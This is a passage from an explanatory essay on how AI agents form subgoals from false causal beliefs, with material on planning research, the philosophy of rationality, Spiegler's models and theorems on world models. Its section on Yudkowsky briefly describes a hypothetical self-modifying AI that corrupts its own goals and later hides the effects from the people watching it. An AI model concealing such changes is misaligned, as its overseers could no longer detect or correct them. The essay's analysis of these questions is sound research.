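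This planner wrongly treats the subgoals as independent, which in effect omits a causal path from each to the other, although nothing in its list of actions is false. A partial-order planner avoids this error because its causal links show that putting A on B would cover B, which must be clear before anything can move it, so it puts B on C first.

False causal beliefs can also force people to change their plans. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. One participant planned to position an orange object and then move a yellow one. But moving the yellow object also moved the orange one, so the participant had to rethink the plan to account for the two moving together.

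### Targets that an agent cannot reach

Besides being wrong about what moist soil does, the robot could be wrong about whether it can make the soil moist, for instance if it hasn't noticed that water runs straight through the pot. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of error in reinforcement learning agents. The agents plan with a "generator", a learned model that proposes future states for the agent to aim at. Some of these states are impossible to reach.

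In one test game, the agent crosses a grid scattered with deadly lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then goes to a monster. Meeting the monster without both items ends the game. Some of the generator's targets are not states of the game, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. For example, the agent cannot put items down, so once it holds both, it cannot return to a state in which it holds neither. It may still plan a route through such a state.

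An agent scores a plan by adding the reward it expects on the way to a target to the value of the state where it expects to end up. If it assumes every target is reachable, it counts the target's value even when it can't reach the target and will end up somewhere else, which makes the plan look good.

In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generator's proposals were impossible at any time and about 5% were out of reach from the agent's current state. These low rates add up when a plan has several steps. One agent, LEAP, commits to a chain of up to three subgoals, and one unreachable subgoal makes the whole chain fail. If LEAP picked three proposals at random, the chance of at least one bad one would be 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. In practice it picks the chains it rates highest, and it can rate an impossible shortcut very highly. LEAP failed so often on a 12 × 12 grid that Zhao and colleagues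 could not usefully analyse the results, so they moved it to an 8 × 8 grid.

Their remedy leaves the generator alone and adds an evaluator that learns to reject bad targets. The evaluator estimates *D*, the number of steps from state *s* to target *g*, with the rule

*D*(*s*, *g*) ← 1 + *D*(*s*′, *g*),

where *s*′ is the next state. *D* is zero once the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the game ends first. An unreachable target never brings the count down to zero, so its estimate keeps growing with training until the agent discards it.

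The choice of training examples matters as much as the rule. A common method trains an agent on states that it reached in the same round, so it learns almost nothing about impossible targets. Zhao and colleagues drew half of their examples from the same round, a quarter from the generator's own proposals, and a quarter from other rounds of the same task. A state that the agent reached in an earlier round may be out of reach now, and the evaluator can learn this only if its training includes examples from other rounds.

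They trained agents on 50 versions of the game for 1.5 million steps, tested them on 80 new versions, and repeated the whole process 20 times. With the evaluator, LEAP and a second planning agent chose unreachable targets much less often and did better on the new versions. The same was true in a simpler game with no sword or shield to collect. Both games are small, and the researchers could compute exactly which states an agent could reach. They also attached the evaluator to a more modern agent playing Atari games, but a preliminary run of 100,000 steps showed negligible gains, which they attributed to too little training.

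### Language models with a wrong model of their surroundings

Language models bring general knowledge to planning, and some of it is false in the environment where they act. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) includes the log of a model that recommended searching the kitchen first because food is usually there, but objects in that simulated house start in random places. In a case from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a model retrieved memories of similar pickups that had worked and predicted that an agent could take a soap bottle out of a bin, but the action had no effect. In both cases the model relied on a link that did not exist. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

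*SIMMER* (2026) compares the failures of several language models on plans that a simulator can execute. The most common failures came from ignoring physical limits. For example, a model would have an agent that could hold only one object grab an egg while already holding a bowl, or slice a lemon without first picking up the knife. In the egg example, the model misses a precondition of the action, so it never adds the subgoal of putting down the bowl. Some models did better than others overall, but they failed in similar ways.

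Other agents are a further source of error. In the board game Diplomacy, all players move at once, so the effect of an order depends on the other players' orders. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a test in which an agent played in a language model's simulation of the game, and researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine. The plans looked more successful in the simulation than they were in the real engine. Using a language model to choose between possible moves helped mainly when the other players' moves were known.

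None of this shows whether agents notice their mistakes. Liu and colleagues give some figures, because they compared their human players with published records of language models playing the same games. The models ran inside "harnesses", software that gives a model things like memory and tools for testing its ideas. With the help of another language model, the researchers looked for false beliefs about the rules that a player had accepted, leaving out mere guesses, and for failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal:

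| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed games | 144 | 119 |
| False beliefs accepted | 15 | 593 |
| Corrected later | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |
| Failed attempts at a goal or subgoal | 1,002 | 822 |
| Recovered later | 916 (91%) | 728 (89%) |

The models did not necessarily have more false beliefs than the people. Liu and colleagues point out that models write their beliefs down in notes and code, where researchers can check them, while people do not say everything they think. The rates of correction are easier to compare, although 15 beliefs is a very small sample. About a quarter of the false beliefs in each group were never corrected, as far as the records show, and the players still completed their games.

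### Irrational, or merely mistaken?

The plant-care robot chose badly in the world where water rots roots, but it may not have reasoned badly. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume allowed that we may call a desire unreasonable when someone misjudges causes and effects and so picks a means that will not produce the end. Strictly, he thought, the judgement is at fault and not the desire. He added that the desire goes away as soon as the person sees the mistake. A subgoal that depends on a belief behaves the same way.

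In a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams held that the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has one. If he does drink it, his belief and desire explain why, and he is not being irrational.

Raz also separates the reasons people have from their rationality. He locates irrationality in the process of thinking rather than in its result. His example is a woman who has decided to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but never intends to make one. Her thinking is faulty whether or not the car is worth having. Oddly, Raz notes, someone who rationally pursues an impossible goal may put a lot of effort into it, which an irrational person avoids by never taking the necessary steps.

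David Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, a reply to Raz, describes a woman who believes that something valuable is at A and something worthless is at B, when the reverse is true. She goes to B because she isn't paying attention to her own beliefs, and finds the valuable thing. Sobel thinks she has made a mistake even though she was lucky. He distinguishes "executive" failures, where people do not follow their own view of things, from "investigative" failures, where the view itself is inaccurate.

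The plant-care robot can fail in either way. In each case below it believes that moist soil helps:

| | Moist soil does help | Moist soil rots the roots |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waters | rational and correct: 0.75 | rational but mistaken: 0.05 |
| Robot fails to water | irrational: 0.30 | irrational but lucky: 0.30 |

In the right-hand column, the irrational robot does better. This is a good reason not to judge an agent's reasoning by a single outcome.

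A robot that is "merely mistaken" may still be at fault for holding its belief. Sobel notes that people ought to believe what the best evidence they can gather supports, even though such a belief may turn out to be false. When the first leaf turned yellow, the robot may have had good grounds for thinking that its plant was thirsty. But if it could have compared the leaves before and after watering and hasn't done so by the tenth watering, it has failed to investigate properly, even though it is still acting sensibly on what it believes.

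The distinction is useful because the two failures need different repairs. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Martha Pollack worked on programs that infer what a person is trying to do. In one of her examples, a caller wants to talk to Kathy and asks for the hospital's phone number, but Kathy has already gone home. A program that considered only plans that would work could not make sense of the request. Pollack therefore treated a plan as a set of intentions and beliefs, where some of the beliefs may be false. A helper who sees that the caller wrongly believes Kathy is still at the hospital can give the caller her home number.

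Some failures of AI agents look more executive than investigative. *Aegis* (2025) sorts the failures of agents on simulated office and customer-service tasks. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, they often gathered the information they needed but then used it wrongly. This accounted for 75% of failures on airline tasks, 88% on retail tasks, 60% on file-system tasks and 33% on customer-records tasks. In some of these cases, the model could reliably carry out the same operation in isolation, so the paper attributes the failures to distraction by the surrounding text. Correcting such an agent's model of the world would not help much, because the right information was already in its input. The comparison with Sobel's inattentive woman is loose, however, because having a fact in its input is not quite the same as believing it.

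### Are these the least worrying failures?

A plan that fails because of a false causal belief is a "non-malicious mistake", Yudkowsky's term for a failure in which an AI simply fails to achieve its own terminal goals. In other failures, those goals have changed or the AI has misunderstood them. He considers non-malicious mistakes "some of the least terrifying" failures, mainly because the AI's own goals give it a reason to correct them, whereas an AI that has stopped caring about people has no such reason to correct that failure. After a non-malicious mistake, the AI will judge the result to be bad, trace the mistake to its source, and change whatever caused it, so that each mistake makes the next one less likely.

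The results from ARC-AGI-3 give this some support, since the language models corrected about three quarters of their recorded false beliefs. But Liu and colleagues counted only completed games, and a player that never corrected a crucial error would probably not have finished. Players could also restart a level after a mistake, while a doctor or a power station operator may not get a second attempt.

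Wanting to correct a mistake is also not enough. The robot with the yellowing plant keeps watering because it wants the plant to be healthy. To correct its mistake, it has to notice that something is wrong and then identify which belief is false. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, lists reversed and misattributed causes among the sources of bad plans, and notes that an agent may misread feedback and adjust its reasoning in the wrong direction. A causal link that the agent fails to recognize is even harder to catch, because the agent has taken no action that could visibly fail. If the robot doesn't water the plant and it dies, the robot can conclude that the plant would have died anyway.

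Yudkowsky's second reason is that an AI needs intelligence to do much damage, and he expects a more intelligent AI to make fewer mistakes. This helps only if the power to do harm grows with intelligence, but people can give a fairly poor planner that power by connecting it to powerful equipment. Yudkowsky does not want designers to rely on the argument either. He recommends that an AI that can do real damage but cannot yet avoid blunders put off dangerous actions until it has improved. He thinks waiting is easier for AIs than for people, who have to take risks to keep up with one another.

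His remaining reason is that he expects the people watching to see harmless mistakes first, as with subgoal stomp, perhaps a hundred of them before one that damages the AI's concern for people. But he also describes a "Nightmare Scenario" in which a young AI that can modify itself makes an innocent error that wrecks its goal system. Nobody notices at the time, and the AI is not yet clever enough to find the error. By the time the effects appear, the AI is clever enough to hide them.

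The plant-care robot could have a smaller version of this problem. Suppose it accepts the update that would make it care about clean windows, because it falsely believes the update will improve its watering. This is an ordinary mistake about cause and effect, but afterwards the robot no longer wants healthy plants, so it has no motive to undo it. Yudkowsky's reassurance therefore holds best for mistakes that an agent can notice, survive and reverse, and that don't change its goals.

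His advice to wait is also limited to agents that suspect they might be wrong. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of its belief that moist soil helps, and thinks there is a 10% chance that moist soil rots the roots. It would still water, because watering has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.68. If it could test the plant first and leave it alone when the test showed a risk of rot, the expected value would be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.705, so the test is worth 0.025 to the robot. A robot that is completely sure that moist soil helps would not give up anything for the test, even if watering actually kills most of its plants.

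## Why can false causal beliefs last, and how accurate must a capable agent's be?

A false causal belief can survive any amount of experience if the agent's own behaviour keeps producing data that fit it. For example, the plant-care robot polishes leaves because it mistakes shine, an effect of good health, for a cause. It will correctly record that polishing makes leaves shiny and that plants with shiny leaves are healthier than plants with dull ones, so it may go on polishing forever.

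Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind limit how wrong an agent can be and still perform well. They cover only agents that cope with many changes to their environment or achieve many different goals, so neither has to apply to the leaf-polishing robot.

### The dieter's dilemma

The economist Ran Spiegler's "dieter's dilemma" has the same structure as the robot's mistake. He derives it in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017), lecture slides that draw on his article *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016). An agent repeatedly decides whether to take a dietary supplement. Good health is worth 1, and taking the supplement subtracts *k*. The supplement has no effect on the agent's health, which is good half the time. It does affect the level of a blood chemical, which is abnormal only when the agent is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement.

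The true causal diagram therefore has one arrow from the supplement to the chemical and another from health to the chemical. The agent reverses the second arrow, so it believes that the supplement affects the chemical, which affects health.

Suppose the agent takes the supplement on a quarter of all days. Its records for 1,000 days would look like this:

| | Healthy, normal level | Unhealthy, normal level | Unhealthy, abnormal level |
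|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement (250 days) | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| No supplement (750 days) | 375 | 0 | 375 |

The chemical's level is normal on 625 days, and the agent is healthy on 500 of them, or 80%. The agent is never healthy when the level is abnormal. The supplement guarantees a normal level, while without it the level is normal half the time. The agent concludes that the supplement raises its chance of good health from 40% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 0) to 80%, although the supplement doesn't actually improve its health.

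If the agent takes the supplement with frequency *q*, the level is normal on a share 0.5 + 0.5*q* of days, so the chance of good health given a normal level is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1/(1 + *q*). The perceived gain is

1/(1 + *q*) − 0.5 × 1/(1 + *q*) = 1/(2(1 + *q*)).

This is 0.50 for an agent that never takes the supplement and 0.25 for one that always does. The more often the agent takes it, the more unhealthy days have a normal level, and the less a normal level indicates good health.

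The agent's habit therefore influences the belief that is supposed to justify the habit. Spiegler looks for a "personal equilibrium", a frequency that the agent has no reason to change given the beliefs that this frequency produces. If *k* is below 0.25, the perceived gain always exceeds the cost, so the agent always takes the supplement. If *k* is above 0.50, it never does. In between, the agent must be indifferent, and setting the perceived gain equal to *k* gives *q* = (1 − 2*k*)/(2*k*), which matches Spiegler's formula. The true loss is *k* each time the agent takes the supplement:

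| Cost (*k*) | How often the agent takes it | Perceived gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | always | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | always | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 67% of the time | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 25% of the time | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | never | 0.50 | 0 |

The average loss is greatest at a cost of 0.25 and then falls, because the agent takes the supplement less often as it gets more expensive. In this example, the agent's average loss can never exceed 0.25. Spiegler's *Behavioral Causal Inference* derives upper limits on such losses for a related mistake, in which people control for the wrong variables when they estimate an action's effect.

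The same arithmetic applies to the robot if half of all plants are healthy and only unpolished sick plants have dull leaves. If the penalty for polishing is 0.05, the robot will polish the leaves every time.

In a working-paper version of *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, Spiegler (2014) also applies the idea to a government choosing between austerity and higher spending. Growth is high half the time under either policy, and debt is high only when the government spends more and growth is low. A government that thinks debt causes low growth will see austerity as a subgoal of growth. If it values the social programmes lost to austerity at less than 0.25 (with high growth worth 1), it will always choose austerity.

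### Why accurate statistics do not expose the error

The agent's basic statistics are all correct. It knows how often the supplement goes with a normal level and how often a normal level goes with good health, and it multiplies these two probabilities, as with the pasta water. Its mistake is to assume that, at a given level, it is equally likely to be healthy with or without the supplement. In the records above, the agent was healthy on all 375 normal-level days without the supplement but on only 125 of the 250 with it.

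Its overall forecast is correct too. It expects an 80% chance of being healthy on a quarter of days and a 40% chance on the rest, which averages 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 50%, the true figure. Spiegler (2020), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, proves that an agent's average estimates are correct, whatever the true probabilities, if and only if its causal diagram is "perfect". A perfect diagram has an arrow between any two variables that it shows as causes of the same third variable. The dieter's diagram is perfect because no variable in it has two causes. An agent with a perfect diagram would therefore find nothing to correct if it checked only whether its forecasts were right on average.

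An agent that always takes the supplement is even harder to correct. It expects to be healthy 50% of the time with the supplement, and it is. It wrongly expects only 25% without the supplement, but it has almost no occasion to find out. (Spiegler assumes that agents occasionally slip and take the other action, since otherwise an agent that never skipped the supplement would have no data about skipping it.)

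Comparing health on days with and without the supplement would reveal the error, because the figure is 50% for both. Spiegler gives two reasons why an agent might not make this comparison. Its causal model leads it to look at some correlations and not others, and the data may be hard to get. For example, a pharmacy may record who takes the supplement and their chemical levels, while a clinic records chemical levels and health. Someone with both sets of records could estimate each link in the chain but could not see that the supplement and health are unrelated.

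An agent that believed simply that the supplement affects health would also have the wrong diagram, but the error would do no harm in the long run, because the agent would estimate the effect directly and find that it was zero. With little data, it could still wrongly conclude that the supplement helps. If it tried the supplement one day and skipped it the next, it would have a 25% chance of good health on the first day and poor health on the second.

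Direct comparison also fails when people act because things are going badly. Spiegler quotes the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who note that most diseases that prompt a visit to the doctor clear up by themselves. A patient who recovers after taking an antibiotic naturally credits the drug, but one who recovers without treatment doesn't credit the doctor's inaction. Similarly, a robot that fertilises its plant only when it looks poor will often see it improve, even if the fertiliser does nothing.

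A belief can also change who acts on it. Oster (2020), in *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors*, used data on diet and vitamin supplements to show that health recommendations do this. When research links a habit to good health, people who already look after themselves may be the first to adopt it, which makes the habit look better in later data. She concludes that spurious findings can be "self-reinforcing".

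This bias can be large. Suppose half of a population exercises, 80% of exercisers and 40% of non-exercisers are healthy, and a vitamin pill has no effect on health. If half of each group takes the pill, 60% of takers and 60% of non-takers are healthy. Now suppose a mistaken report that the pill works leads 80% of exercisers but only 20% of non-exercisers to take it. Then 72% of takers and 48% of non-takers are healthy, which looks like evidence that the report was right.

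### What an experiment would show

Deciding at random who takes the pill would fix the problem in the vitamin example. Exercisers would then be equally common among takers and non-takers, and the 24-point gap would disappear. The dieter could likewise toss a coin each day to decide whether to take the supplement, and record its health. After 100 days with the supplement and 100 without, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 25 points would be easy to detect.

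Random choice doesn't help an agent that interprets the results using its old model. Suppose the dieter tosses the coin for 200 days but looks only at the two links in its chain. The chemical will be normal on about 150 days, and the agent will be healthy on about 100 of them, or 67%. It will conclude that the supplement raises its chance of good health from 33% to 67%. If an agent had always taken the supplement before this experiment, the results would increase its estimate of the gain from 25 to 33 percentage points.

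The agent could also test the false arrow directly by changing the chemical level some other way, such as with a different drug that affects nothing else, and seeing whether its health changes. This intervention on the chemical, like washing the stains off a smoker's fingers, would leave health at 50%. Similarly, the robot could polish some plants at random and check whether they recover more often than the rest.

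Spiegler's agent would have no reason to run either test, because it adjusts the probabilities in its causal diagram to fit the data but never doubts the arrows. An agent that gave some weight to other diagrams would have a reason to experiment, though perhaps a weak one. If taking the supplement subtracts only 0.05, learning the truth gains the agent only 0.05 each time, so a test that is more trouble than that would be worth running only if the benefit added up over many days.

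### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent can also make errors by learning from its own actions as if someone else had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls these errors "delusions" and describes how they arise in sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. To use such a model as an agent, one can train it to continue a record of an expert's observations and actions, then carry out the actions it predicts.

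Suppose the recordings come from a gardener who can read the labels on the pots. Half the plants need moist soil, and she waters 90% of those. The others are cactuses, and she waters 10% of them. The recordings show her actions but not the labels. When a recording shows her watering a plant, the model should raise the probability that the plant needs moist soil from 50% to 90%, because she has read the label.

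If the model waters its plant and treats that action like one of the gardener's, it becomes 90% confident that the plant needs moist soil, and 99% confident after a second watering. But the model chose to water without seeing any label, so its action is no evidence about what the plant needs.

The false confidence can outweigh real evidence. Suppose 80% of plants that need moist soil perk up after watering, compared with 20% of cactuses, and this plant does not perk up. If the model started at 50%, it should lower its probability that the plant needs moist soil to 20%. If it had already raised that probability to 90% because of its own watering, it ends up at 69%. It then predicts about a 65% chance that the gardener would water the plant, instead of 26%, and is likely to water it even though it is probably a cactus.

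Unlike the dieter's mistake, this one can happen even if the model has learned the gardener's behaviour perfectly, because it comes from ignoring who acted. According to *Shaking the foundations*, the agent must treat each action it has taken as an intervention, so that it learns only from the action's effects. This requires access to a causal model.

The paper also explores training sequence models to make this distinction. The teaching signal for observations is what actually happened, while the signal for actions is counterfactual, roughly what the expert would have done in the learner's place. This training is unnecessary if no hidden factor influences both the recorded actions and the observations. If the gardener could not read the labels either, her choices would carry no extra information about the plants, and neither would the model's. The paper accepts that delusions may not matter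 much in many applications.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. This result is stronger than the 1970 "good regulator theorem", which is often said to prove that a good controller needs a model of what it controls. As the paper points out, the 1970 theorem shows only that there is an optimal controller whose action is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial.

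Richens and Everitt measure performance by "regret", which is how far the expected utility of the agent's policy falls below that of the best policy. The changes to the environment are interventions that set or alter a variable's value regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of such interventions. For example, the robot's owner might keep the soil moist with 70% probability and otherwise let it dry out. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the changed environment. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment, and has to judge their risks without experimenting on them.

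The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision affects its utility but not the variables in the environment that influence utility, as when a doctor assesses a risk without changing it. The second is that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything. Given these assumptions, an observer who knows the utility function and sees what an optimal agent does after each change can recover the complete causal diagram, with its probabilities, for the variables that influence utility. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences, such as a variable changing the spread of the utility without ever changing its average.

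The proof looks for points at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose the robot must decide whether to enter its plant in a flower show. Entering is worth 1 if the plant is healthy and −1 if it is dead, and staying at home is worth 0. With probability *r*, the owner keeps the soil moist, and otherwise the owner swaps in a dead plant. If *p* is the probability that moist soil produces a healthy plant, entering has an expected value of

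*r* × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) − (1 − *r*) = 2*rp* − 1.

The robot should enter when *r* is above 1/(2*p*). An observer can vary *r* to find where the robot changes its decision. If the robot switches at *r* = 62.5%, then *p* = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.80.

The observer can repeat the test with dry soil, mixing in a healthy plant instead of a dead one. The robot will now enter when *r* is low and stay at home when *r* is above 71.4%, which implies that 30% of plants in dry soil are healthy. Since 80% and 30% differ, the observer can infer from the robot's decisions about the show that soil affects health, even though the robot does not need to see the soil and moist soil has no value of its own. The full proof works backwards from utility in this way, one variable at a time.

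If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.05, it might switch at any point where the value of entering is between −0.05 and 0.05, so the observer's estimate of *p* could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. For small regrets, the possible error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered diagram. With regret as high as 0.05, for example, an observer could not tell whether fertiliser raised *p* from 0.80 to 0.82.

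Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose low-regret policies after such changes. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments, they recovered causal models from agents' decisions and compared the models' errors at different levels of regret. These environments were tiny, with two hidden variables and a choice between two decisions.

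An agent can be badly wrong about an action and still have low regret if the action has little effect. If the supplement subtracts only 0.01, the dieter's regret is never more than 0.01, whatever happens to its health or its blood, even though it thinks the supplement is worth 0.25. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because skipping the supplement is always the best decision, which violates the second assumption.

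### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

The first theorem doesn't cover most robots, because a robot's actions usually change the things it cares about. A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers such agents. It concerns an agent that can pursue many goals in a single, unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues wanted to settle an old dispute about whether flexible behaviour requires a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could simply react to what it senses.

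The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* stages, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Richens and colleagues call the stages "sub-goals", but they are given as part of the task, so they need not be subgoals in the belief-based sense.

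The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves each goal with at least 90% of the best achievable probability. The theorem says that an observer can work out the probability *P* of any transition from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a true probability of 80%, this gives the following limits:

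| Longest goals (*n*) | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 stages | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 stages | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 stages | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have learned a good deal if it can handle very long goals.

The proof gives the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose pouring water moistens the soil 80% of the time, and the robot will pour 100 times, letting the soil dry in between. It can aim either for moist soil at most *r* times or for moist soil more than *r* times, and its actions show which it has chosen. It should choose whichever is more likely, which is "more than *r*" when *r* is low and "at most *r*" once *r* reaches 80. The switching point reveals the probability of moist soil to within about one percentage point. A less competent agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate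 less precise. The agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal, since the proof uses only *n* goals of this type.

The need for accurate causal beliefs depends on looking several steps ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, its policy gives no information about the size of the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. The plant-care robot's weekly decision is similar, because its watering shows only that it thinks more than 5% of plants need moist soil.

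The researchers also tested the method on agents that all broke their assumption by failing completely at some goals. These agents learned from random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions, and the theorem guaranteed nothing about what they had learned. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved at about the rate the theorem would predict as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

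### Where a capable agent can still be wrong

Both theorems are about broadly capable agents, and narrow ones can keep large errors in their causal beliefs. The plant-care robot only decides whether to water, so it can greatly overestimate how many plants need moist soil and still have zero regret. The error would matter only if the robot also had to make other decisions, such as the one about the flower show.

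Success in familiar conditions is also little evidence that an agent's causal beliefs are accurate in conditions it has never faced. The 2024 theorem requires low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes must still know some of the causal model, but not all of it. A robot that has worked only indoors could have an accurate model of tap water and a false one of rain.

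The 2024 theorem covers only variables that influence an agent's utility, so an agent can be wrong about anything else. The robot, for example, could be mistaken about what makes the floor wet if the state of the floor doesn't affect its utility. If people do care about the floor, the robot could do serious damage because of a false belief that never lowers its own performance.

The 2025 theorem also guarantees little about rare events. If a transition happens once in 1,000 tries and an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 stages, the theorem allows an error of nearly 0.005 in the transition's estimated probability. That is almost five times the true probability, so the agent need not have learned whether the event ever happens.

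An agent can know exactly what each of its actions leads to and still not know which effects cause which others. If watering makes the soil moist and the leaves shiny by the next time a robot looks, the robot may not know whether the moist soil makes the leaves shiny or the reverse. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in its present environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. The robot would need to know this if someone else started polishing the leaves. So an agent with subgoals may choose the right actions while having a false belief about which of their effects brings about its final goal.

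The 2025 theorem also assumes that nothing is hidden from the agent, but the dieter and the sequence model both go wrong when something important is easy to miss or impossible to see. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

It is also debatable what it means for an agent to "contain" a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense. A sceptic could accept the theorem and still doubt that the agent has the kind of causal beliefs that would give it subgoals.

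A variant of the theorem assumes that the agent acts competently according to its own subjective model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers what the agent believes, with the same limit on the error, but it no longer gives any assurance that those beliefs are correct.

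## How can an observer tell which subgoals an AI system has?

An observer who sees only what a system does can mistake a false belief for a strange goal. Suppose somebody watches the plant-care robot water a plant whose roots rot in moist soil. As before, 10% of such plants are healthy at the end of the week if watered, and 30% if left dry. Any of these three invented robots would water it:

| Robot | Terminal goal | What it thinks moist soil does | Value of watering | Value of not watering |
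|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | healthy plant | helps | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Plant-killing | dead plant | rots the roots | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Moisture-seeking | moist soil | anything | 0.95 | 0 |

The plant-killing robot gets a payoff of 1 for a dead plant. It waters the plant because it correctly expects 90% of watered plants to die, compared with 70% of dry ones. The owner could stop the mistaken robot by telling it about the roots. This would not stop the other two, because the plant-killing robot already has this information and the roots don't matter to the moisture-seeking robot's goal.

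For the robots that care about the plant, let *V* be how much more the robot values a healthy plant than a dead one, and let *D* be how much it thinks watering raises the chance of a healthy plant. The robot waters whenever *V* × *D* is above 0.05. The product is 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 for the mistaken robot and (−1) × (−0.20) = 0.20 for the plant-killing one. An observer could find the product by raising the penalty for watering until the robot stopped, but wouldn't know whether both factors were positive or both negative. A Dexter could get both signs wrong for the Sinisters, and conclude from their campaign to drive on the left that they want more accidents.

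### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues propose a test that requires no knowledge of a system's goals. The observer guarantees an outcome that the system's behaviour would have produced, and checks whether the system then behaves differently. If a robot stops watering once somebody else keeps the soil moist, it was watering to moisten the soil.

Their Definition 13 makes this precise with a "policy oracle" Γ, which gives the policy that the system adopts in each version of its environment. Let *M* be the original environment and π = Γ(*M*) the policy that the system follows there. The system *behaviourally intends* the outcomes of the variables *O* if *O* is part of a set *Y* for which

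Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with each variable in *Y* fixed, in its listed settings, at the value it has under π).

As in Definition 6, the set and the lists must not contain anything unnecessary. But the formula contains no utilities, and *M* is now the objective model, so an outside observer can apply it.

The two definitions are equivalent if the system maximises its expected utility after every possible intervention and chooses π over an alternative only if π is strictly better (Theorem 14). The proof starts from the fact that guaranteeing what π would have produced anyway leaves the value of π unchanged. If an optimal system switches to another policy after the guarantee, that policy must have become at least as good as π, as Definition 6 requires. Conversely, if the guarantee makes an alternative better than π, an optimal system switches to it. If the guarantee only makes them equal, the system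 still switches, because it chooses π only when π is strictly better.

Optimality is a strong condition. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a system able to cope with so many changes must have a largely accurate causal model. Theorem 14 therefore guarantees nothing about a system with false causal beliefs.

Ward and colleagues warn that the observer's causal model must match the system's. Otherwise the observer can infer the wrong intention, as with the mistaken robot. Suppose the observer knows that watering will kill this particular plant, and arranges for the plant to die whether or not the robot waters it. When the robot learns that the plant is doomed, it stops watering, because it can no longer help. Its behaviour changed when the observer guaranteed the plant's death, so by Definition 13 it intended that death. By Definition 6 it did not, because in the robot's own model watering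 does not kill plants.

Other tests can separate the three robots, provided that each robot knows what the observer has done and believes what the observer shows it:

| What the observer does | Mistaken robot | Plant-killing robot | Moisture-seeking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees moist soil | stops watering | stops watering | stops watering |
| Guarantees a dead plant | stops watering | stops watering | keeps watering |
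| Shows that moist soil rots the roots | stops watering | keeps watering | keeps watering |
| Offers a healthy or a dead plant, with the same soil | chooses healthy | chooses dead | has no preference |

An observer can distinguish the mistaken robot from the plant-killing one by correcting the mistaken belief, or by offering a direct choice between a healthy and a dead plant, since beliefs about soil have no bearing on that choice. Guarantees alone are not enough to distinguish the two robots.

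### Early tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

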